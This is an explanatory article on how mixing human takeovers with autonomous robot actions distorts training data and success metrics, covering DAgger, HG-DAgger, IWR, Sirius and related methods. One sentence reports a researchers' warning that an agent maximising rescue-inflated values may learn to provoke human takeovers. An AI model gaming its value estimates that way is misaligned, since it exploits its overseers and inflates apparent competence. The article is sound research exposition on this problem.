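# How mixing human interventions with autonomous actions contaminates training data

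## How human and machine actions end up in the same training data

Robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents often improve by training on records of their own work. While such a system is still unreliable, a person usually watches it and takes control when something goes wrong. The record of that attempt then contains both the machine's actions and the person's, and engineers use all of it in the next round of training.

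Problems arise when the training procedure cannot or does not distinguish human actions from machine actions. It may then count a success that depended on a person's rescue as evidence of the machine's skill, or train the machine to repeat the error that made the rescue necessary. "Contamination" here means such wrong inferences from mixed sources. The term does not imply that human corrections spoil the data. They are often the most useful data available because they cover the situations in which the machine fails.

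### One recorded episode

A robot arm has to pick up a mug and set it on a shelf. Its policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does (usually a neural network), steers the gripper toward the handle and misses. An operator who has been watching takes over by remote control, closes the gripper on the handle and hands control back. The policy then carries the mug to the shelf. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses much the same sequence to illustrate what a log should contain. Suppose that the log runs to 200 steps, each with a camera image and a movement command:

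| Steps | In control | What happens | Part of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | policy | the arm approaches the mug | autonomous segment |
| 76–90 | policy | the gripper drifts wide and misses | autonomous segment, just before the takeover |
| 91–130 | operator | the gripper moves back and grasps the handle | intervention segment |
| 131–200 | policy | the arm carries the mug to the shelf | autonomous segment, resumed |

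An intervention is any moment when an overseer replaces the agent's action. If the overseer keeps control for a while, as the operator does here, the intervention is called a takeover.

A raw log doesn't mark step 76 as the start of the trouble. People react late, so someone has to estimate the delay. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) found that their operator took about two seconds on average to react, or roughly 15 robot actions, and they separated those 15 steps from the rest of the robot's behaviour. For *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark built from human takeovers, an annotator marks an interval, typically 10 to 40 frames long, from the earliest frame at which the failure may have begun to the frame by which it had certainly occurred.

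During steps 91 to 130, the policy can still compute actions, but they no longer control the arm. The action the policy computes is the proposed action, and the movement the arm makes is the executed action. In the autonomous segments, the two are the same. A control label stored at every step records whether the policy or a human produced the executed action.

Many logs lack some of these fields. A second survey with the same main title, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), recommends storing the policy's original action, the human's change to it, the executed result, the reason for the intervention, and its start and end times. It also warns against saving only the smooth stretch after the takeover, because a model may attribute the human's behaviour to the policy.

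### What training extracts from the record

The simplest way to use the log is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to reproduce recorded actions. Given pairs of a state *s* and an action *a*, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to maximise the average of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*), the log-probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action. For example, given the image from step 100, the network should output the movement that the arm made at step 100. The objective does not account for who or what chose the movement, or for how good the movement was.

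Cloning suffers from covariate shift, a gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts. If every demonstration shows a gripper well lined up with the handle, the network has no example to follow once a small error leaves the gripper two centimetres to the left. Its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. An intervention supplies the missing example, because the operator acts from a state the robot got into. HG-DAgger, in which a human expert takes control at will, is based on this idea.

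In a simulated nut-assembly task, Liu and colleagues capped storage at 500 of more than 3,000 trajectories, discarding those with the least human intervention first. The policy performed at least as well as when it was trained on all of them.

Even correctly labelled corrections can harm a policy if they are mixed in the wrong proportion, which is a separate problem from contamination. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision and language model. On two of their three tasks, an equal mix of demonstrations and interventions produced a worse policy than demonstrations alone. They attribute this to the mix skewing training toward intervention states.

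In reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, the mixture can also distort the value function, which estimates the future reward that follows from a state or an action. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give a simple version in *π∗0.6* for robots that fold laundry and make espresso. Each step subtracts one point, successful completion subtracts nothing further, and failure brings a large penalty. In a successful episode, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left. In the mug log, the value is −69 at step 131. At step 90, just before the takeover, it is −110, and the operator performed 40 of the 110 remaining steps.

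### The mixed behaviour policy

For a simulated car with a human supervisor, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the rule that generates the data as

executed action = *I* × human action + (1 − *I*) × agent action

where *I* is 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise. The combination of agent and overseer is the mixed behaviour policy. It is what actually drove the car, and it can be far better than the agent.

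Suppose that at a certain bend the agent proposes steering correctly 70 percent of the time and toward the barrier 30 percent of the time. The human blocks every move toward the barrier and steers correctly instead. All of the executed actions are then correct, so a log of executed actions alone contains no trace of the fault. Finding it requires the agent's proposed actions, or at least labels showing who was in control.

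The formula doesn't specify what makes *I* switch to 1. Liu and colleagues let it depend on the state, and Li and colleagues on the state and the action that the agent proposes. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the switch with a probability that depends on the recent history, a choice based on watching people do the job. The human and the policy can also share control. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a system for robot hands, has a mode that blends the operator's input with the policy's command. A yes-or-no control label describes such a step poorly because neither party alone produced the movement.

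### Four errors

Behaviour cloning gives step 85 of the mug log, where the gripper drifts wide, the same weight as step 40. The learner therefore copies the mistake that preceded the human intervention. Liu and colleagues found that a standard cloning method performed poorly on their own deployment data, and they attributed this to copied suboptimal behaviour.

Rewards can make matters worse. The mug episode ended in success, and if training credits that success to every step, it reinforces the drift that forced the operator to step in. Fang and colleagues point out that when an episode fails after a takeover, assigning the outcome to every step also penalises the human's corrections. In episodes with a takeover, they therefore assign the outcome only to the steps that the policy carries out after the last takeover. Their best policies succeeded in 92, 88 and 38 percent of trials on three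 two-armed tasks, against 36, 44 and 12 percent for training on demonstrations alone. The method also changed how training weighted individual steps, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the change in how outcomes were assigned.

The absence of intervention can also be misread as approval, though there is a decent case for reading it that way, since an attentive supervisor who leaves the robot alone has presumably seen nothing alarming. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turned both intervention and non-intervention into constraints on the value function, and their system learned collision avoidance from about one minute of expert control. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the rule in more detail. Training reinforces states without intervention as good and treats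 states as bad starting shortly before the takeover, to allow for reaction time.

It is hard to tell how long before an intervention the problem began. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. At each moment, they compared the robot's action with the best available one, and the results were nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. The difference was in the robot's recent progress, since people took over after it had stalled or lost ground. The data can therefore include many steps from a stalled robot that nobody approved of, even though nobody interrupted them.

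A takeover is also weak evidence of disapproval. Some operators took over only because they preferred another solution, such as grasping from the left when the policy was set to grasp from the right. This was a pilot study in simulation, and its eight participants cannot represent all supervisors, but it counts against any rule that treats a lack of intervention at a given step as approval of that step.

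The third error arises because the observations can reveal who is in control. An arm under human control tends to move differently and end up in different places. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) demonstrates this with two detectors meant to recognise when a robot needs correcting. One detector, trained on states inside human corrections, fired in none of 10 fresh autonomous runs. The other, trained on the robot-controlled states just before each takeover, fired in all 10. That doesn't show that it fired at the right times, and on a marker-insertion task it detected only 17 of 36 takeovers in held-out data. Still, the contrast suggests that the first detector had learned to recognise situations that arise under human control and seldom occur when the robot works alone.

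A policy can make the same mistake. For example, it might learn to close the gripper when it detects some sign that the operator has the controls. That sign is always present at the right moment in training but never appears when the policy runs unaided. Researchers call this causal confusion, which means relying on a cue that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it.

The last of the four errors is to value a state on the assumption that a human will rescue the robot. At step 90 the gripper has missed the mug, and the robot alone might never finish. The value computed from the log is still −110, a slow success, because the operator was there to help. This value correctly describes the human-robot team, but it is wrong when training uses it as a forecast for the robot alone. Li and colleagues warn that an agent that simply maximises such values will fail once the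 human leaves, and may even learn to provoke takeovers.

One remedy is to keep rewards earned after a human takes over from raising the estimated value of the robot's earlier actions. *TORL-VLA* (Zheng et al., 2026) trains an additional value function that does this. When a stretch of mostly robot-chosen actions is followed by a stretch of mostly human ones, the procedure drops all later reward from the estimate and subtracts a fixed penalty. The robot closed a latch in 29 of 30 trials with this component and in 26 without it. That difference could easily be chance, although results on two other tasks also favored the component.

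There is also evidence that training can succeed despite this error. Amin and colleagues kept whole episodes, including those a human had rescued, gave each episode one success label, and marked every human correction as a good action. Their robots more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs. An inflated value does harm when it makes a bad action look better than a good one, and how often that happens depends on the task and the learning rule.

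### A success rate with two authors

The same confusion affects how people measure competence. Suppose a robot attempts 100 episodes under supervision. It finishes 60 unaided, 30 succeed after a human takes over, and 10 fail. The log shows 90 percent success, but that figure includes the takeovers, so it doesn't measure how well the robot would do with nobody there.

Let *u* be the number of takeovers in which the robot would have finished without help. Its unaided success rate is then (60 + *u*) / 100, which is between 60 and 90 percent because *u* can be anywhere from 0 to 30. This assumes that the operator did not cause any of the 10 failures. If the operator did, the upper limit would be higher.

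Extra records narrow the range. In the table below, the figures for reviewed takeovers and reruns are invented for illustration.

| What the log holds | What it settles | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| outcomes only | 90 successes, with an unknown amount of help | 0–90% |
| outcomes and control labels | 60 successes without help | 60–90% |
| a review of each takeover as well | 18 needed, 5 unnecessary, 7 unclear | 65–72% |
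| saved states, with the policy rerun from each takeover | 8 of 30 reruns succeed | about 68% |

Reviewing takeovers by cause is practical. In a vehicle field test in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a rater who did not know which controller was driving classified all seven takeovers. Four followed errors in the planned path, one followed an outdated command, and two had causes external to the controller. A plain count would have treated those two as controller failures. But an external cause does not prove that the vehicle would otherwise have completed the drive, so some takeovers stay in the unclear group however careful the rater is.

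Rerunning the scene tests more directly whether a takeover was necessary, but it requires restoring the scene exactly. *FailPoint-X* restores saved states so that a human operator can attempt a recovery, and the same method would let the policy attempt one. When the scene can't be restored, the policy's logged proposals are weaker evidence. If the policy kept proposing roughly what the operator did, the takeover may have been unnecessary.

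The cleanest way to measure a policy's performance is to run separate trials without human help. Zheng and colleagues count a full run as a failure if anyone intervenes, even if the intervention could have saved it. Liu and colleagues also had to test the policy alone, because the human-robot team succeeded in 100 percent of episodes and its success rate therefore didn't measure how well the robot performed by itself. Unaided trials take time and sometimes damage equipment, and a small number of them gives an imprecise estimate. With 100 trials and a true success rate of 70 percent, the usual margin of error is about nine points either way.

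Counting takeovers is easier, and many teams do it. *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots, reports both the number of takeovers per episode and the fraction of steps under human control. For the mug log, these would be one takeover and 20 percent. Both figures describe the operator's workload. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cautions that one intervention can be counted as safety, training data and evidence of autonomy at the same time. If the operator in the 100-episode example had skipped 10 of the 30 takeovers and the robot had then failed in all 10 episodes, the number of takeovers would fall by a third with no change in the policy. Logged success would drop to 80 percent, and the range for unaided success would narrow to between 60 and 80 percent.

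## Driving with a human who can take the wheel: DAgger and HG-DAgger

In behaviour cloning, small errors can have serious consequences on long tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which an expert labels the states that the learner itself reaches. HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, lets the expert decide when to take control and adds to the training data only what the expert does while in control.

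### How a small error grows

Suppose that a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in the kinds of situations the expert demonstrated. The task has *T* steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar, and every action from then on is wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the expected loss in this case. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup> and leads to a loss of *T* − *t* + 1. Summed over all steps, the expected loss is roughly ε*T*²/2 when mistakes are rare. It grows with the square of *T* because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left after it.

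With ε = 0.001, a 200-step task loses about 19 steps on average and a 400-step task about 71. The general bound in Ross and colleagues' paper is

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

where *J* is the expected total cost, π the learner and π\* the expert. Many real tasks are more forgiving, but there are problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

### DAgger, step by step

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning on those demonstrations yields a first policy.
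2. In round *i*, a mixture of the two drives. At each step, the system executes the expert's action with probability β<sub>*i*</sub> and the learner's action otherwise.
3. The expert labels every state visited, including those in which the learner was in control.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole set.
5. After the last round, the designers keep whichever policy does best in validation.

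The expert's share β usually starts at 1 and shrinks. In the simplest version, it drops to 0 after the first round, so the learner then does all the driving.

In the mug episode, the gripper was drifting wide at step 85. Cloning the raw log teaches the policy to repeat that drift. DAgger instead pairs the image from step 85 with the movement the expert would have made there. The learner's mistakes influence which states enter the data, but they never become targets for imitation, so mixed control doesn't contaminate the targets and training doesn't need a control label. However, DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action for every state, even while somebody else is driving.

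Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game, with a human steering as the expert and a simple linear controller as the learner. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Cloning did not improve with more demonstration laps, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to them.

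### Why the bound can be linear

Now let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner itself reaches. Suppose also that one wrong action, followed by expert control to the end, adds at most *u* to the total cost. Compare a run in which the expert takes over after *t* steps with a run in which the takeover comes one step later. Only one learner action separates them, so their expected costs differ by at most *u* times the chance of disagreement at that step. Moving the takeover from the start of the task to the end takes *T* such changes, which gives

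*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

With *u* = 5 and ε = 0.001, the learner loses at most one step on a 200-step task and two on a 400-step task.

This depends on several assumptions, the first being that mistakes are recoverable. A car that drifts toward the edge of its lane can steer back, so *u* is small, but if the car goes over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. Some policy of the chosen type must also match the expert well across all the states collected, including the awkward ones from early rounds. The proof also requires a training method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this from strongly convex losses, which neural networks generally lack. The number of rounds has to grow roughly with *uT*. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last.

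The two values of ε aren't interchangeable either. A learner often reaches harder states than the expert does, so its error rate there may be higher.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) narrowed the gap in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by analysing cloning with the log-probability objective. Cloning's error also grows linearly if the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert exactly, and one rule applies at every time step. Without further assumptions, labels on the learner's own states cannot improve on this linear growth. The squared term returns when the policy has to learn a separate rule for each time step.

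Human experts are rarely so consistent. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that random noise sometimes replaces the expert's action. Under this assumption, the number of demonstrations cloning needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whereas labeling the learner's own states keeps the growth polynomial. This is again a reason to use DAgger, at least when the expert's errors are random. But asking people to label states they don't control introduces new errors.

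### Labels from someone who isn't driving

A driver turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. If the learner does all the driving, the expert's labels don't affect the car, so the expert has to guess what each correction would have done. If control switches at random, the wheel works only some of the time. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a delay in the steering. People who feel a delay tend to overcorrect, and over time they may change how they drive, so that their labels no longer describe their normal behaviour.

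Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured the effect with ten students who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student produced two training sets of 60 runs. The first contained only demonstrations by remote control. The second contained 20 such demonstrations and 40 robot runs, which the student watched at half speed and labelled with a mouse. Policies trained on the first set succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the second.

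Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own remote-control movements through the labelling screen. The correlation between their labels and their original movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. The labelled runs also took the robot into states that required more complicated movements, so poor labels probably don't explain the whole gap. In a simulated grid world with a computed expert and a flexible learner, the two ways of collecting data did equally well.

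### How HG-DAgger works

In HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, the learner drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes uninterrupted control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. The procedure records state-action pairs only while the human is in control, adds them to the original demonstrations and retrains the learner. The control label is essential because it determines which steps the learner will copy. The method relies on a human who can spot danger and react in time, so it doesn't suit tasks where trouble develops too fast.

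HG-DAgger also learns a risk threshold. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks that each propose an action. If the networks disagree, the situation is probably unlike the training data. Kelly and colleagues measure this disagreement with a number called doubt, which combines the variances of the proposals for each control. For example, variances of 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed give a doubt of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The system records the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average over the last quarter of takeovers, because earlier takeovers involved weaker policies and are less informative about the final one. In these experiments, Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, never to trigger a takeover.

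### On a simulated road and in a real car

The task was to weave between stationary cars placed roughly every 30 metres, in random lanes, on a two-lane, one-way road. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels. Each then had five more rounds of 2,000 labels, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because the policy needed less help. For DAgger, the expert's share of control started at 85 percent and was multiplied by 0.85 each round.

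In simulation, on eight test layouts, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the learner took more control, but they did not test this. HG-DAgger changed both the quality of the labels and the selection of states, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

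The doubt threshold predicted collisions and road departures. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre from starting points below the threshold and 7.5 from starting points above it. Road departures were also 20 times rarer from starting points below the threshold.

For the road test, a real car drove among obstacles that existed only in simulation. A safety driver monitored it while a second person, who could see the simulated road, supervised from an extra steering wheel and pedals. Each finished policy drove five layouts:

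| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares the distributions of steering angles, and lower values are more human-like. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. A car that crashes once per kilometre on average still has a 37 percent chance of completing a kilometre without a crash, so these numbers can't distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger. The cloned policy's six departures are harder to attribute to chance. Kelly and colleagues treat the road test as a sign that the method deserves further trials.

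### The cost of discarding autonomous segments

In the mug log, HG-DAgger would keep steps 91 to 130 and drop the other 160. That removes the drift at steps 76 to 90, so the learner can't copy it. It also removes the approach and the carry to the shelf, which the policy did well.

The effect of discarding autonomous data depends on the learning rule. Pure cloning loses little, because training a policy to repeat what it already does adds little. A method that learns values loses more, since it needs bad actions and their outcomes for comparison. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives the unused autonomous data as one reason HG-DAgger needs more samples than necessary. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop robots, uses the segment the human replaced as a negative example and pairs it with the human's correction from the same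 starting point. Other systems keep the autonomous steps but weight them differently.

The corrections themselves are valuable. In the robot tests in *EgoRecovery* (2026), policies trained only on ordinary demonstrations never recovered from a failed state. Adding 50 robot recovery demonstrations to the training data raised the average recovery rate to 52.5 percent.

Still, a training set made of human corrections over-represents difficult situations. Kelly and colleagues limited this by keeping the 10,000 original labels, so corrections made up slightly less than half of the final data. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, reports that in hindsight the effort put into recovering from hard states might have been a mistake. The starting positions in the final were mostly easier than expected, so some of that effort was wasted.

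The human's data also leave out the moments just before the takeover. They begin after the gripper has missed, so they show how to recover from a mistake but not how to avoid it. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can move the robot back by up to five seconds and start the correction there. This helps if the objects are still where they were, but moving the arm back doesn't put a dropped mug back in its gripper.

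### DeMaVLA and DreamVLA

Human gating is now common in training vision-language-action models. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a 6.6-billion-parameter model that folds shirts, skirts, trousers and towels with two arms. An operator takes over when the robot's state looks unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal, and only those intervals enter the training data. In 20 trials per garment type, the model succeeded 92.5 percent of the time on average, against 76.3 percent for π<sub>0</sub>, an established robot model fine-tuned on the same folding tasks. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and Su and colleagues did not test a version without the corrections, so it is unknown how much human gating contributed to the 16-point difference.

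*DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) provides that kind of control for a simulated humanoid robot, though with an automated expert instead of a person. The expert is a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state, while the learner sees only camera images, its own joint readings and an instruction. When the learner fails, the procedure restores the simulator to a random moment in the failed run and lets the expert continue from there. It keeps the expert's segment only if the expert completes the task.

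The learner started from 200 expert trajectories and gained 200 corrections in each of three rounds. For comparison, a second learner trained on 800 ordinary expert trajectories:

| Training data | Pick up object | Open drawer | Press button | Walk and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary trajectories | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 ordinary trajectories | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 200 ordinary + 600 corrections | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

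Each figure comes from 100 trials. On the two picking tasks, the learner's success rate stayed at zero with four times as much ordinary data, but rose to 54 and 18 percent with corrections. The drawer result could easily be chance, and the button result is only suggestive. Matching the number of trajectories probably favours the ordinary data, if anything, because corrections start partway through the task and so tend to be shorter.

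This is strong evidence for collecting expert data in states the learner reaches, but it leaves out the problems that come with human intervention. The automated expert has no reaction time and never takes over out of habit, and some restarts can precede the error because they come from random moments. Park and colleagues also note that dropping unsuccessful corrections may leave difficult situations under-represented.

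### What a falling intervention rate measures

Su and colleagues expect interventions to become rarer as the policy improves, and they call the intervention rate a practical signal of whether to collect more data. This use is reasonable because once takeovers are rare, for whatever reason, another day of supervision will produce few corrections. But a low rate is much weaker evidence that the policy has become competent.

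*Recova* (2026) describes a system that helps robots recover from failures. On a task in which a robot draws a mahjong tile, humans took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. The policy completed 12.5 percent of episodes in the first round and 85.7 percent in the fourth, so the improvement looks real. But the policy did not succeed in one of the last seven episodes, even though no human took over. Seven episodes is also a very small sample. Even if the true takeover rate were 35 percent, seven episodes in a row would pass without a takeover about one time in twenty.

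The rate depends on more than the policy:

takeover rate = P(trouble) × P(takeover, given trouble) + P(no trouble) × P(takeover, given no trouble)

An operator who has come to trust the robot waits longer and steps in less often, which lowers both takeover probabilities. Easier episodes lower the probability of trouble. Suppose a policy needs help in 60 percent of episodes with a crumpled shirt and 10 percent with a flat one. If the share of crumpled shirts falls from half to a fifth, the takeover rate drops from 35 to 20 percent even though the policy hasn't changed.

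Task order may also have affected the amount of data collected for DeMaVLA. Su and colleagues collected 21.9 hours for shirts, then 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. They attribute the decline to skills carried over from earlier garments. But trousers had the lowest final success rate, at 75 percent, while towels reached 100, so a small amount of added data did not reliably mean that the robot had mastered the garment.

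Letting the robot decide when to ask for help removes the effect of the operator's mood, but the number of requests is still an ambiguous measure of the policy. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), the robot asks for help when a score crosses a threshold, and a late takeover lowers that threshold, so the same policy may then ask more often. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) kept its rule fixed and measured unaided success separately. On a block-stacking task, unaided success rose from 75 to 80 percent between the last two rounds. The paper's measure of return on human effort, which divides the human-robot team's success rate by one plus the share of episodes with a takeover, fell from 0.731 to 0.643. With 20 trials per round, those values correspond to requests for help in 6 trials and then 8. The changes in unaided success and requests are both small enough to be noise, but someone looking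 only at the requests would have concluded that the policy was getting worse.

To separate the explanations, a team can save the policy from each round and test old and new versions without help on the same starting conditions. It can also bring the old policy back unannounced, in random order with the new one, and count how often the operator takes over. If only one thing has changed, the results should look like this:

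| What changed | Unaided success on the same starts | Takeovers when the old policy returns |
|---|---|---|
| the policy improved | new version does better | back to the old rate |
| the operator became more trusting | no difference | still low |
| the episodes became easier | no difference | old rate on the old starts, low on the new ones |

Several of these may change together, so the team needs both tests. The takeover count is informative only if the operator can't tell which version is running.

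An easier way to check the operator is to use recordings. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) compares automatic takeover rules by applying them to the same 50 recorded, unaided runs per task, all from one frozen policy, because a real intervention would change the rest of the run. A person could watch the same recordings at the start and end of a project and mark when they would have stepped in. Marking a moment is easier than supplying the correct movement, so the labelling problem that Laskey and colleagues found should be milder here. But someone watching a video has no robot to protect, so they may wait longer than they would at the controls.

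## Robots that learn from when people step in: Sirius and MILE

HG-DAgger learns only from what the human did during a takeover, but the timing of the takeover also carries information about the robot's own steps. An operator who takes over just as the gripper reaches a handle has shown which part of the task is hard, and probably disliked what the robot did just before. Several methods use this timing to weight or score the autonomous segments instead of discarding them. How well these methods work depends on how accurate their assumptions are about when and why people step in.

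### Takeovers at the hard parts of a task

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. Their argument starts from bottlenecks, the parts of a task where only a narrow sequence of actions works. For example, a robot that inserts a coffee pod slightly off-centre hits the rim of the holder. Cloned policies tend to fail at such points, so people tend to take over as the robot enters a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. Their takeovers therefore show where the bottlenecks are and how to get through them.

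Because human-controlled steps are scarce, IWR gives them extra weight. Let ρ<sub>*I*</sub> count how often each state-action pair occurs under human control and ρ<sub>*R*</sub> how often it occurs under robot control. Training then draws examples from the distribution

*q*(*s*, *a*) ∝ α ρ<sub>*I*</sub>(*s*, *a*) + ρ<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *a*)

where α is the number of robot steps divided by the number of human steps. In the mug log α is 160/40 = 4, so each human step counts four times as much as a robot step, and the two groups each supply half of the training examples.

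The robot's steps are there to hold the policy in place. Without them, retraining may change the policy so much that it gets into new kinds of trouble, for which nobody has supplied a correction. Mandlekar and colleagues justify this by treating the human as someone who curates a dataset, choosing the distribution *q* of runs that maximises

E<sub>*q*</sub>[log *R*] − KL(*q* ‖ *p*<sub>π</sub>)

The first term favours runs with a high return *R*. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises runs that differ from those the policy π produces by itself. A human who helps only where necessary roughly solves this problem. The derivation is a reason to keep the robot's steps, but it doesn't determine α. Mandlekar and colleagues chose the equal split because it worked well across their datasets without tuning.

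They tested IWR in simulation, with operators who watched the robot in a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone. One task was to thread a rod through a ring, and the other was to load a coffee machine and close its lid. Every method started from 30 demonstrations per operator and then received the same amount of new human-controlled data:

| Method | Threading (one operator) | Coffee machine (three operators) |
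|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| more full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR without the extra weight | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Operators collected separate data with each intervention method here, so IWR may have benefited from better data as well as a better learning rule. But when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, IWR still reached 87.3 percent on threading and 85.6 percent on the coffee machine, so the learning rule accounts for most of the gain. It is less clear how much of that comes from the extra weight, because training on all steps equally gave 86.0 percent on the threading data collected with IWR, almost the same as IWR itself. The figures also come from the best saved version of each policy, which makes every method look better.

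Under IWR, the policy still learns to copy the drift at steps 76 to 90 of the mug log, because those steps belong to the robot's group, though they get less weight than in plain cloning.

### Four classes of data in Sirius

Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues built, removes the drift. It sorts the data into full demonstrations, interventions, the 15 robot steps before each intervention, and all other robot steps. If *P*(*c*) is the share of class *c* in the data and *P*\*(*c*) is the share it should have in training, each step in the class gets the weight

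*w*(*c*) = *P*\*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)

Liu and colleagues set *P*\* to one half for interventions and to zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the other robot steps get whatever is left. Suppose that the training set consists of the mug log and 50 steps of demonstration. The methods so far would then divide the training weight as follows:

| Class | Steps | Plain cloning | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
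|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrations | 50 | 20% | 56% | 12% | 20% |
| interventions | 40 | 16% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 steps before the takeover | 15 | 6% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| other robot steps | 145 | 58% | 0% | 35% | 30% |

IWR pools demonstrations with robot steps, so increasing the weight on interventions reduces the weight on demonstrations. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid this because demonstrations are especially useful in the early rounds, when the robot's own data are poor.

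The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The robot went through three rounds of supervised work and retraining. Sirius outperformed the best earlier methods on all four tasks, with success rates 8 percent higher in simulation and 27 percent higher on the real robot. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 32 trials of each method's most promising version.

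Ablations on first-round data from the simulated tasks support the design. Performance fell whenever Liu and colleagues dropped the special treatment of demonstrations, interventions or pre-takeover steps. It peaked when interventions had half the total weight. Lower weights made too little use of the corrections, while higher ones made the data too uniform.

They also trained a value-based method, implicit Q-learning, on the data that Sirius had collected. It did worse, and they suspect the data was the reason. The operator had rescued every run, so the method had no failures from which to learn which states were dangerous.

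Both IWR and Sirius copy most of what the robot did on its own, on the assumption that its ordinary behaviour is reasonable. That is plausible for a policy that already succeeds half the time, as Mandlekar and colleagues' did, but a poor assumption for one that cannot yet do the task.

### When nobody steps in

A weaker reading of non-intervention is that the robot's action was acceptable, which doesn't make it worth copying. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, an extended version of their 2020 paper, assume that the human considers some state-action pairs good enough. The human leaves the robot alone as long as it stays among them and takes over as soon as it leaves. Their learner, usually called EIL, has a cost function *Q* and always picks the action with the lowest cost. The data put three constraints on that function:

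- *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* for robot steps that the human let pass
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* for the last robot steps before a takeover
- *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for each human action *a* and every alternative *a*′

*B* is an arbitrary threshold, set to 0 in the experiments. If the cost at step 40 of the mug log is 0.3, training lowers it to 0 and then stops. Another action at step 40 may have an even lower cost, and the learner can choose that action instead.

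Unlike an ordinary value function, *Q* does not have to agree with what happens later in the run, so the operator's eventual success can't make the earlier drift look good. The second constraint also trains the learner to avoid trouble, which HG-DAgger does not do. Spencer and colleagues give a counterexample in which a policy imitates every recovery perfectly and still keeps getting into situations that require one.

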